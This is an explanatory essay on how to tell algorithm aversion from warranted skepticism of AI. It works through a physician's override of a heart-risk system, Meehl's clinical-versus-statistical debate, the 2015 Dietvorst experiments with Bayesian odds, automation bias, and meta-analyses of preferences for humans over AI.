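# How to tell algorithm aversion from warranted skepticism of AI

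## What algorithm aversion is and what calling it a bias requires

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as good. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study it because people who reject good advice from software make worse decisions. The term usually implies that these people are making an error. For example, an emergency physician examines a man with chest pain. An AI system that estimates heart attack risk rates him as low-risk and recommends sending him home, but the physician admits him anyway. A hospital administrator, who has read that the system predicts heart attacks better than physicians do on average, calls her decision irrational.

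The administrator may be right, or the physician may have watched the system fail on patients much like this one, or she may never have seen the figures the administrator has in mind. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which is true. Her distrust is warranted skepticism if her own evidence and interests support it, even when the AI turns out to have been right about the man with chest pain.

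### Trust, distrust and reliance

In this literature, an algorithm is a mechanical rule, meaning a well-defined, step-by-step procedure that turns data into a decision and that a computer could carry out. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds that rules built on the rates of past events were called machine learning a decade ago and are called AI today. A checklist that adds up risk factors and a large neural network are therefore both algorithms, though a person may have good reason to treat them differently. An algorithm's output is advice when a person is free to accept, adjust or reject it.

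Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to serve their purposes in a situation where its failure would harm them. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, take the condition about harm from an influential model of trust in organizations, which holds that people with nothing to lose can cooperate without trusting each other. Researchers call trust that matches how well a system performs "calibrated trust." Reliance is the behavior of acting on what the AI recommends. Trust and reliance often differ. A clerk may follow software he distrusts because his employer requires it, and a physician who trusts a system in general may still set its advice aside for one patient.

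Distrust is the expectation that a system, or the people who run it, may fail or harm the user, which is more than a lack of trust. Someone who has never used a system has little trust in it but may not distrust it either, whereas a distrustful user is wary and keeps watch. Peters and Visser argue that trust and distrust can both be strong at once, as when someone makes full use of a tool while constantly monitoring it for trouble. They concede that much of the organizational psychology research on this distinction restates common sense instead of testing it, but everyday use of AI offers many examples. A lawyer may let a chatbot tidy the wording of a letter without checking it, then look up every reference it gives because chatbots sometimes invent them. A question about whether this lawyer trusts AI is useful only if it names the task.

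### From Meehl's question to a named bias

The dispute dates back at least to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasting human behavior, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a patient will respond to treatment. Meehl asked whether a formula or an expert's judgment predicts better from the same facts. About 20 comparisons existed by then, and the formula equaled or beat the experts in every one, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

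Some of these formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 Illinois offenders to count, for each man, how many of 21 factors favored success on parole. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. Grove later gathered 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgment. The formula won in 64, the experts won in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. A win meant a margin of roughly 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula did.

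Recht gives a mathematical reason for this record. Take all the patients for whom a forecaster has identical data, and let *q* be the share of them who go on to have a heart attack. Under Meehl's rules the forecaster must give every one of these patients the same prediction, *p*. Let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, with *y* equal to 1 for a heart attack and 0 for none. The average penalty for the group is then

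*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

The only fact about the patients in this expression is the rate *q*, so the best prediction depends only on *q*. If the penalty is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², the best *p* equals *q*. For example, when 30 in 100 such patients have a heart attack, the best forecast for each of them is 30%. A formula carefully built on past rates will come close to *q* as long as future patients resemble past ones. An expert with the same data can at most match the best forecast, and Grove and Meehl point out that experts do not even apply their own weightings consistently.

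Recht calls this metrical determinism. Once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average, that choice determines which procedure is best. Averages are a sensible measure for a parole board or a hospital that decides thousands of cases. They are less conclusive when the decision-maker knows something outside the shared data, or answers to the one patient in front of her. Meehl recognized the problem of outside knowledge and illustrated it with a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A person who notices the leg will predict better than the statistical table. Meehl replied that saying "this one is different" is a kind of guess, and that we can count how often such guesses are right.

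Most practitioners went on trusting their own judgment over formulas. Grove and Meehl answered 17 objections to formulas one by one before turning to the psychology behind this. They then suggested that practitioners feared for their jobs and self-image, were attached to their theories, disliked the thought of a machine outdoing a mind, and, above all, had a poor scientific education. They concluded that using the less efficient of two procedures in such weighty matters is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical." The verdict is harsh, but they were justified in discussing psychology because they had dealt with the arguments first. Some of their answers have aged better than others. Lacking evidence on how fast formulas go out of date, they made light of that worry. Recht cites later findings that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly in practice, and that medical risk assessments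 may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err, and named this algorithm aversion. Related labels such as technophobia and robophobia imply that the distrust comes from fear.

Writers have since used the term in a neutral sense and a loaded one. In the neutral sense, it means a preference for humans over algorithms, which a researcher can establish by counting choices. In a 2020 literature review, Ekaterina Jussupow, Izak Benbasat and Armin Heinzl used the loaded sense, defining algorithm aversion as a "biased assessment" of an algorithm that shows itself in negative behavior and attitudes toward it, compared with a human agent. Counting choices does not establish that an assessment is biased. The definition at the head of this section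 also requires that the algorithm be at least as good as the human. This helps to establish bias but is not enough, because a person may still prefer the human if nobody has told her how good the algorithm is, and it would be odd to call her biased for that.

### What turns a preference into a bias

The philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that bias in people is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. In a Princeton Alumni Weekly excerpt from his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), he traces the word to lawn bowling, where makers weighted one side of each ball with lead so that it always curved to the same side. Because the departure must be systematic, a single mistaken refusal to take an algorithm's advice is not enough to show bias. The norm must also be more than a custom. If a vendor recommends that physicians accept nine in ten of its system's suggestions,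 that alone does not make it wrong to accept eight.

This account explains why accusations of bias so often draw a countercharge, a pattern Kelly discusses in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*. Johnson (2024) notes in *Varieties of Bias* that each side judges the other by the norm it takes to be right. The administrator thinks physicians ought to maximize correct predictions over all patients, while the physician may think she ought to act on everything she knows about this patient. Each will see the other as biased, and repeating the accuracy figures will not settle which norm is right.

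Many cases of bias violate the norm of treating like cases alike, and this norm fits algorithm aversion well. If the physician would have accepted the same advice from a colleague with the same record of accuracy, she seems to be treating like cases differently. The dispute is then over whether the cases are alike in every respect that ought to count. The comparison with human advice also distinguishes an aversion to algorithms from a general reluctance to take advice. A critical review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who repeatedly makes the same wrong call, but against both teams equally. The reviewer finds this referee incompetent rather than biased, and takes the case as a counterexample to Kelly because the errors are systematic. Similarly, a physician who dismisses advice from colleagues and software alike may be bad at taking advice,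 but she has no special aversion to algorithms.

The reviewer's second objection has broader consequences. Kelly counts truth, or accuracy, among the norms that a person is biased for systematically violating. The reviewer replies that people who long ago believed the sun goes around the earth were wrong but not biased, because they were following the evidence they had. On this view, a thinker should fit belief to the evidence, even when the evidence misleads. This seems right, and it means that showing a belief is false is not enough to show bias. A physician who has seen five of an AI system's errors and none of its thousand successes will underrate it. Her estimate is false, but she has not violated any norm unless she ignored a record she could have consulted or should have known that five remembered errors are a poor sample.

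Johnson defends a neutral account on which a bias is any assumption that settles a question the evidence leaves open, so a bias need not be a fault. The human visual system, for instance, assumes that light comes from above, and usually gets shapes right because of it. A nurse who has lived through several failed software launches and expects the next one to disappoint has a bias in this sense, and perhaps a useful one. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, replies that many typical cases of bias do not involve such open questions, while Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to Kelly's own proposal that the word has a separate, innocent sense. A reader can judge a refusal to use AI without settling this dispute, because people who call distrust of AI a bias nearly always mean it as a criticism, and that criticism requires a norm that the distrust violates.

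Anyone who accuses a person of algorithm aversion therefore needs to provide three things. The first is a description of the behavior, exact enough to show a pattern and to show how the person treats comparable human advice. The second is the norm that the behavior violates, with a reason to think it applies to this person. The third is an account of what the person knew or could reasonably have found out. The administrator in the opening case has so far offered only a single refusal and an average.

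### Automation bias, the opposite charge

People also follow machines too readily. Automation bias is following an automated cue without checking it against available evidence, or despite contrary evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first form weak and liken it to negligence. In the strong form, the operator has seen the contrary evidence but gives the machine more weight. The absence of an alert can also act as a cue. For example, a pilot may fail to correct a drift in altitude because the autopilot gives no alert, even though the altimeter clearly shows that the plane is off its planned altitude.

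Jovchevski and colleagues attribute an error to automation bias only if the operator could have known the system was wrong. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may show automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. An unreasonable workload can also rule out automation bias. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds checking targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender before approving them. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify a target, they argue, the resulting deaths should be attributed to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not to automation bias.

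The charge of algorithm aversion should meet the same standard as the charge of automation bias. In a footnote, Jovchevski and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as the opposite tendency, in which people discount an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm "demonstrably outperforms human judgment." The description doesn't specify to whom this must be demonstrated. If the pilot can be accused of automation bias only when contrary evidence was available to him or her, then the physician can be accused of aversion only when evidence in the AI's favor was available to her. Without that requirement, people could use hindsight to make one charge or the other after almost any bad outcome. If the physician had sent the man home on the system's advice and he had collapsed in the parking lot, the same administrator could have accused her of automation bias.

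A reader can test a charge of algorithm aversion by asking the following questions in order. Those about fear and prejudice come late for the same reason that Grove and Meehl addressed motives only after the arguments.

1. What exactly did the person refuse, and what did she know at the time?
2. What did the study behind the charge measure, an attitude or a behavior, and against what comparison?
3. Is the AI better than the human alternative in the place where people use it?
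4. How much reliance would have been right?
5. When people overrode the AI, did the results get better or worse?
6. Did the person have reasons that are not about accuracy?
7. Do fear, ignorance or prejudice explain the refusal better than her reasons do?
8. Who is making the charge, and what entitles them to make it?

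## Establish what the person refused and what they knew

The experiments that introduced the term "algorithm aversion" make a good first test because the researchers controlled what each participant saw before turning the algorithm down. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies and is subtitled "People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err." "Erroneously" could mean that participants bet on the worse forecaster or that they reasoned badly from what they knew, and a participant can do either without the other.

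### What participants turned down

In Study 1, 361 people in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read short files on real past applicants, with details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They then forecast each applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. A statistical model also forecast these percentiles from the same data.

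The experimenters assigned people at random to four groups. One group practiced on 15 applicants and, after each, saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the results but made no forecasts. A third group made forecasts and saw the results but not the model's forecasts. The control group skipped the practice.

Everyone then faced ten official forecasts, each worth $1 if it fell within 5 percentile points of the truth. Beforehand, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten. Choosing their own forecasts is the refusal that the paper calls aversion. Participants could not use the model for only some applicants or adjust its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm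 when they can adjust its forecasts. A participant therefore only had to think the model was worse than she was, not that it was useless, to choose her own forecasts.

Such a choice depends on people's confidence in themselves as well as in the algorithm. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the experimenters varied the payment rule. People bet on the model less often when a forecast within 20 points was enough to earn the dollar. Their confidence in the model was about the same as under the stricter rules, but they were more confident in themselves. An observer who saw only the choices might have attributed the difference to lower confidence in the model.

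Studies 3a and 3b were run online, with 410 and 1,036 participants. Participants ranked U.S. states by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. Those who practiced did so on ten states, and everyone bet on a single official forecast. Study 3b repeated 3a with a larger sample because the researchers had seen weaker results in similar studies before 3a. Study 4 used the business school task again, with 354 participants, but each chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

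The model was the better forecaster in all five studies. In the Study 1 practice round, its forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average, while people's were off by about 27. In the official round, the average participant would have earned $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts. In the airline task, people's error was nearly twice the model's.

Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it in all four studies that varied this experience. Jason Collins, in *Reproducing the original findings*, recomputed the Study 3b results from the public data and obtained the published figures. In the control group, 54% bet on the model, compared with 60% of people who had seen only their own results, 44% of those who had seen only the model's results, and 42% of those who had seen both. His recalculation rules out an arithmetic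 mistake but adds no new evidence about people, because it uses the original data.

### What the experimenters knew and what participants saw

Dietvorst and colleagues could compare the forecasters over thousands of predictions, and they knew that in the business school task the model's forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the true results, compared with .16 for the human forecasts. A participant saw 15 applicants at most. She read in the instructions that the model was sophisticated, "put together by thoughtful analysts," and used data on hundreds of past students. This gave her a reason to expect good forecasts, but she received no accuracy figure and no comparison with people.

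People who saw only the model's results watched it miss by more than 20 points on average and had no way of knowing that people did worse. Someone who expected to miss by 15 points had a reason to bet on herself. She was wrong about her own ability, but nothing in the experiment had shown her that. Experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) found that people turned away from an AI forecaster when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, but not when it merely did worse than they had expected of it.

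Across the five studies, 82% of the participants who saw both forecasters (610 of 741) saw the model make the smaller average error in the practice round. The share was lower in Study 1, where the sample sizes in a footnote to the paper imply that 29 of the 90 people in this group did not see the model do better. Those among the 29 who bet on themselves were following the only record they had.

Even participants who saw the model win may not have noticed, because feedback came one applicant at a time and they had to keep track of 30 errors to work out who was ahead. Participants in Study 1 also learned only after the practice that a forecast had to fall within 5 points to earn money. Judging from the bonuses, the model managed this about 18% of the time and people about 14%. Over 15 practice forecasts, that is two or three successes for the model and about two for the participant, a difference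 too small to help anyone who tried to remember which forecaster had been right more often.

Participants' confidence in the model also fell once they saw it perform. On a five-point scale in Study 1, it averaged 3.04 in the control group, 2.49 among people who saw only the model's results and 2.63 among those who saw both forecasters' results. At least part of this drop corrected an overestimate of the model's accuracy. The control group thought 47% of the model's forecasts would land within 5 points of the truth, compared with 28% among people who had seen only the model and 37% among those who had seen both forecasters. The true figure was about 18%.

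Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans, and their confidence ratings support this. Seeing the model perform reduced confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, whereas seeing the human perform reduced confidence in the human only in Study 4. But people also expected more of the model at the start. The control group in Study 3b thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and that they themselves would rank 17 perfectly. The real figures were 6 and 2. People who saw only the model's results estimated 15 for the model, an overestimate about 62% smaller than the control group's. People who saw only their own results estimated 8 for themselves, an overestimate about 57% smaller. On this measure, people corrected the two overestimates by nearly the same proportion, and the estimate for the model dropped more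 because the initial overestimate was larger.

### How strongly the practice round favored the model

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a participant could have learned. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the rule as its standard for rational belief about AI accuracy. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

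Suppose a participant starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the model is better than she is by *d* points on average, or she is better than the model by *d* points. In the practice round, her average error exceeds the model's by *x* points. If such gaps scatter around the true gap in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, then the likelihood ratio in favor of the model is

exp(2*dx* / *s*²),

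where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. In Study 1 the average gap was 3.53 points, with a standard deviation of 6.08. For a participant who saw exactly the average gap, *x* and *d* are both 3.53, and the ratio is exp(0.67), or about 2. She should think the odds are 2 to 1 that the model is better. A participant who saw herself ahead by the same margin should think they are 2 to 1 in her own favor.

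The same calculation gives different results for the other studies. The errors below are averages from the practice round for people who saw both forecasters. They are measured in percentile points for the business school task and in ranks for the airline task.

| Study | Task | Human rival | Model's error | Human error | Gap (standard deviation) | Odds for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
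| 1 | Business school | Participant | 23.13 | 26.67 | 3.53 (6.08) | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | Business school | Participant | 22.57 | 29.12 | 6.54 (7.60) | 4 to 1 |
| 3a | Airline | Participant | 4.28 | 8.45 | 4.17 (3.57) | 15 to 1 |
| 3b | Airline | Participant | 4.39 | 8.32 | 3.93 (3.64) | 10 to 1 |
| 4 | Business school | Stranger | 23.11 | 26.68 | 3.56 (6.10) | 2 to 1 |

These odds understate the evidence. The standard deviation describes how the gap varied between participants, so it includes both luck in which applicants came up and real differences in people's skill. Only the luck makes a participant's own record unreliable. Without the differences in skill, *s* would be smaller and the odds for the model higher. Still, a typical participant in Study 1 had only weak evidence that the model was better, while a typical participant in Study 3a had good evidence.

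A reasonable person could also become less sure that the model was better after watching it win. Suppose she is 80% sure that the model is as sophisticated as the instructions suggested. If it is, she is 95% sure that it will beat her, and if it is crude, she thinks the contest is even, so overall she gives it an 86% chance of being better. She then watches it miss by 23 points on average and concludes that it must be crude, which would leave her at even odds. But she also sees it beat her by the average gap, which moves her to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that it is the better forecaster. Her confidence has dropped by 19 percentage points without any mistake in her reasoning.

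### The case for calling it an error

But 67% is still a reason to bet on the model. Participants had to bet on one forecaster or the other, and when both bets cost the same, even weak evidence ought to decide the choice. Dietvorst and colleagues can accept the points above about small samples and inflated expectations and still ask why so many people bet against the model after seeing it do better.

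They checked whether the result was due to participants who had seen the model perform but had not seen it beat the human. With those participants left out, people who had seen the model win were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was clear in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but in Study 3a it was weaker and could have been chance (p = .111).

Study 3b provides the best evidence of a mistake in reasoning. Of the 255 people who saw both forecasters and made a choice, 230 had seen the model win. Only 106 of the 255 bet on it, so at least 124 of the 230, or 54%, bet against a model that had just beaten them, usually by a wide margin. Their bets are harder to defend because people who had seen both forecasters rated the model as the better one on average. They estimated that it missed by 6.5 ranks and that they missed by 8.3. They were right about their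 own error but overestimated the model's, which was 4.4 ranks.

Participants gave these estimates after they had chosen, so some may have shaded their answers to fit the choice. Some of those who bet on themselves may also have sincerely believed they were better, since individual estimates can differ from the group's average. Participants in every group thought the model more likely than a human to produce a perfect forecast, which counts against the explanation that people bet on a human because they hoped for perfection. Among the people in Study 3b who rated the model's chance of perfection above their own, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

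Participants may also have expected to improve. They rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. That assumption is natural for a formula built on past students. But people barely improved in so short a time. In Study 2, their average error was 29.1 points in the practice round and 28.6 in the official one. Participants could hardly have known this in advance, though their 15 practice forecasts should have given them some warning.

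*Not So Averse After All* (Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, 2025) offers another explanation for much of the aversion in this line of research. It points out that people who have worked on a forecast feel it is theirs and are reluctant to give it up for any rival, human or machine. This may help explain why participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger in Study 4 than against themselves in Study 1. It cannot explain the main result, because Study 3b still found a gap of ten percentage points between the control group and the people who saw only the model's results, though neither group had made any forecasts when they chose. Participants in Study 4 had no forecasts of their own to protect either.

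"Erroneously" therefore describes the outcome correctly, since participants in every condition of every study would have earned more, on average, by choosing the model. The word is also a fair criticism of how many participants who saw both forecasters in the airline task reasoned. That criticism is weaker for the business school task, where the typical record favored the model by only about 2 to 1, and the experiments do not support it for people who saw the model's errors but not a human's.

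### Whether people judge algorithms' mistakes more harshly

A critic might reply that the double standard matters more than the odds, since people forgave humans for larger mistakes. Later experiments give mixed support for this. An expanded version of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants did not abandon the AI when feedback showed it making the same error as the human forecaster. It describes them as "quite rationally updating" their view of which forecaster was more competent.

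In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested the double standard with identical track records. They showed 900 people sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next outcome to be a success. Each participant believed the sequences came from an AI, a human forecaster or dice. The share of past successes changed people's expectations most when they thought the source was human, less when they thought it was an AI, and least for dice. If people were quicker to lose confidence in a machine with a bad record than in a human with one, the AI's record should have mattered more. However, the experiment did not vary the size of errors, and its main task was not a choice between forecasters.

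Real decisions can show the opposite of the 2015 pattern. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* analyzes 221,000 insulin doses that patients set either by an algorithm or by their own judgment. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the increase in their use of it after their own mistakes. In a laboratory experiment that reproduced both patterns, feedback favored humans when people made a single decision, as in the 2015 studies, and favored the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. This matters for anyone who cites the 2015 paper against a professional, because a physician who works with a system every day decides repeatedly.

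The kind of mistake a person has seen also matters. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) examines errors that even people with little expertise recognize with confidence. These errors put participants off both a predictive model and a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. Participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake in much the same way, which counts against a special aversion to algorithms. Blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to the aversion in a direct replication of an influential earlier study. The effect weakened when the researchers increased participants' expertise. A user who cannot check most of a system's answers may have only the obvious failures to judge it by, and these are real evidence but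 a skewed sample.

Some findings do support the charge of bias. Kotzian and colleagues gave people with business experience two forecasts to combine, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm. They found very little aversion overall, but participants readily noticed when a human had the better record and often failed to notice when an algorithm did. An algorithm had to be ahead by much more before they saw it as superior. Participants had the evidence in front of them and treated it differently depending on its source, which comes close to the unequal treatment of like cases that a charge of bias requires. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, by Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), participants could recognize that the algorithm was better than a human expert, but they became less willing to use it when the consequences of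 the decision were serious. Ignorance of the algorithm's record does little to explain that reluctance.

### Questions for a new case

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) extends the term to "softer" cases, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about who performs better. This makes the label easier to apply, but without such evidence it is hardly a criticism. Anyone who means it as one can ask the following questions about the person who refused. The example is the physician who admitted the man with chest pain against an AI system's advice.

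- What were her options? She rejected one recommendation about one man. She may accept the system's advice for most of her patients, which the participants in Study 1 could not do.
- What had anyone told her about the system's accuracy, and on which patients? "Sophisticated" is not an accuracy figure, and the average that the administrator read may never have reached her.
- Which results had she seen, and did they include human results on similar cases? If she has seen the system's mistakes but not her colleagues', she is in the position of the participants who watched only the model.
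- Could she find out when the system had been right? As ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) points out, overriding an algorithm need not come from aversion, because the setting in which people work can keep them from learning whether the machine is better. If the physician never hears what happened to the patients she sends home, she cannot correct her opinion of the system or of herself.
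- Did her evidence concern this system and this task? *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. This is reasonable to the extent that success at the tasks goes together. A scheduling program that double-books her clinic tells her little about a system that reads heart tracings.
- How strongly did the evidence favor the system? Odds of 2 to 1 and odds of 15 to 1 both favor it, but only the longer odds make her refusal hard to explain without a mistake in reasoning.
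- Would she have reacted in the same way to a colleague with the same record, including the same obvious mistakes?

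## Check what the study measured

Suppose the administrator cites a study of algorithm aversion to support her charge against the physician. Whether its findings apply depends on what the researchers had people do and what they compared the algorithm with. Researchers in this field mostly use four measures, and the same people can look averse to algorithms on one measure and fond of them on another.

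### Four ways to measure aversion

The simplest measure is a choice between forecasters. In the 2015 experiments, people chose whether their bonus depended on a model's forecasts or a human's, so they had a reason to take the choice seriously. But those experiments also showed that betting against the model doesn't necessarily mean a person thinks it is useless or has reasoned badly.

Weight on advice records how far a person moves toward a recommendation. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. Then

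weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the physician first puts the man's risk of a heart attack at 20%, the AI system puts it at 4%, and she settles on 12%. Her weight on advice is (12 − 20) / (4 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the system, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its estimate. This measure can detect reliance that doesn't show up in her decision. If she admits every patient whose risk is above 2%, she will admit this man even if she adopts the system's estimate of 4%. An observer who saw only the admission would conclude that she had rejected the system's advice.

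Weight on advice is the most informative of the four measures about rationality, but only when researchers know how accurate the person and the adviser are. They can then compare the person's weight with the weight that would have made the estimates most accurate. Without that knowledge, they can't tell whether a weight of 0.3 is too low or too high. Averages also hide differences between people, since a group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group ignored it and the other half adopted it.

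A trust rating records an attitude. Participants might rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust an algorithm to diagnose a disease. Their answers have no consequences for them, and they often get no information about how well the algorithm performs. A low rating shows that a person expects little of the algorithm, but not whether she has good reasons or would reject its advice in practice.

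Researchers measure harshness by describing a mistake, attributing it to a human or an algorithm, and asking how serious it is. A harsher rating for the algorithm may not show that people treat like cases differently, because identical mistakes can have different implications. When one admissions officer misjudges applicants, the damage may stop at one college, but a program that many colleges use may repeat the mistake at all of them.

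### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used weight on advice to test whether people discount advice from algorithms more than advice from other people. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed people's estimates. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

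Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because one believes it comes from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found it again when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs. Participants gave advice a weight of 0.37 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they believed it came from people. The effect appeared even when 286 people predicted how someone would rate a potential date, with weights of 0.38 and 0.26.

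In these experiments the human adviser was somebody else, whereas many studies that find aversion have people choose between the algorithm and themselves. To see how much this matters, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from 2015 without showing anyone a track record. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of the people who could bet on it or another participant, compared with 66% of those who could bet on it or themselves. The two groups had practically the same confidence in the algorithm (average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72), but people had more confidence in themselves (2.86) than in another participant (2.53). As in Study 2 of the 2015 paper, the difference seems to have come from people's confidence in themselves.

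The conclusion also depends on the standard of comparison. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told one group that the advice came from one person picked at random from 314, and the other group that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which again shows algorithm appreciation. But to be accurate, a participant should move about halfway toward one other person's guess (a weight of about 0.5) and almost all the way toward the average of 314 (a weight of nearly 1), because her own guess is only one of 315. By this standard, people fell short by 0.26 with the person and 0.66 with the algorithm, so they underused the algorithm's advice more even though they gave it more weight. This need not mean that they distrusted algorithms, since many people do not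 know how much averaging improves a guess.

Logg and colleagues gave the photograph task and three forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in U.S. national security and to 301 members of the public. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This is evidence that reluctance to take advice made the professionals less accurate, but not that they had a special aversion to algorithms. The evidence about accuracy is thin because it rests on three forecasts. For one of them, the advice put the chance of an event at 12% and the event happened, so people who ignored the advice did better.

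### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people and found an average preference for humans of *d* = −0.21. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and here it is negative when people respond less favorably to AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.21 means that a random person responding to an AI will respond less favorably than a random person responding to a human about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

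Results varied widely around this average. In the full output of the analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, the range that should contain 95% of true effects in new comparisons runs from −1.20 to 0.78. If those effects also follow a bell curve, about a third of comparisons would favor AI. The same output breaks the average down by the kind of study:

| Type of comparison | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| AI against a human expert | −0.27 |
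| AI against a human who is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs as well as the human | −0.23 |
| AI performs better than the human | −0.11 |
| Each participant responds to both AI and human | −0.38 |
| Each participant responds to only one | −0.19 |
| Feelings about AI | −0.31 |
| Behavior toward AI | −0.22 |
| Judgments such as how competent AI is | −0.11 |

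The figure for equal performance is the best evidence of bias here, if participants knew the AI and the human were equally good. When the AI was better, the remaining preference for humans was small enough to be due to chance. But the analysts could classify the AI's relative performance for only 165 of the 440 effects. In 137 of these, or 31% of the total, the AI was at least as good as the human, as the definition of algorithm aversion requires. The overall average of −0.21 therefore doesn't measure people's bias against better algorithms.

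Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it." Their breakdown partly supports this. The effect is twice as large when participants respond to both an AI and a human, and it disappears when the human is not an expert. They also report that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons barely support this. Effects were somewhat smaller when participants had money at stake or when researchers recorded actual behavior, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The 21 effects from field settings were slightly more negative than the rest.

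The average preference for humans shrank from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in studies from 2020 onward, and it had disappeared for judgments such as competence. The analysis includes no studies after 2023, so it is a poor guide to how people respond to the much stronger systems of 2026.

In *AI aversion or appreciation*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task where people tend to favor AI, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where they resist it.

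According to MIT Sloan, the business school where co-author Jackson Lu teaches, a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personal treatment the task needed, so the ratings are a stand-in for what the original participants believed. The ratings also change what the −0.50 means. In the supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation*, an analysis without eight outliers assigns 300 effects to the conditions where people preferred humans, and AI had a low capability rating in 273 of them. People who prefer a human because the AI seems less capable are not showing algorithm aversion in the sense that implies an error, unless they should have known better. The other 27 effects, where AI seemed more capable but the task seemed personal, are more relevant to whether people made an error. People preferred humans there too (*d* = −0.43), but whether that was an error depends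 on whether personal treatment really mattered.

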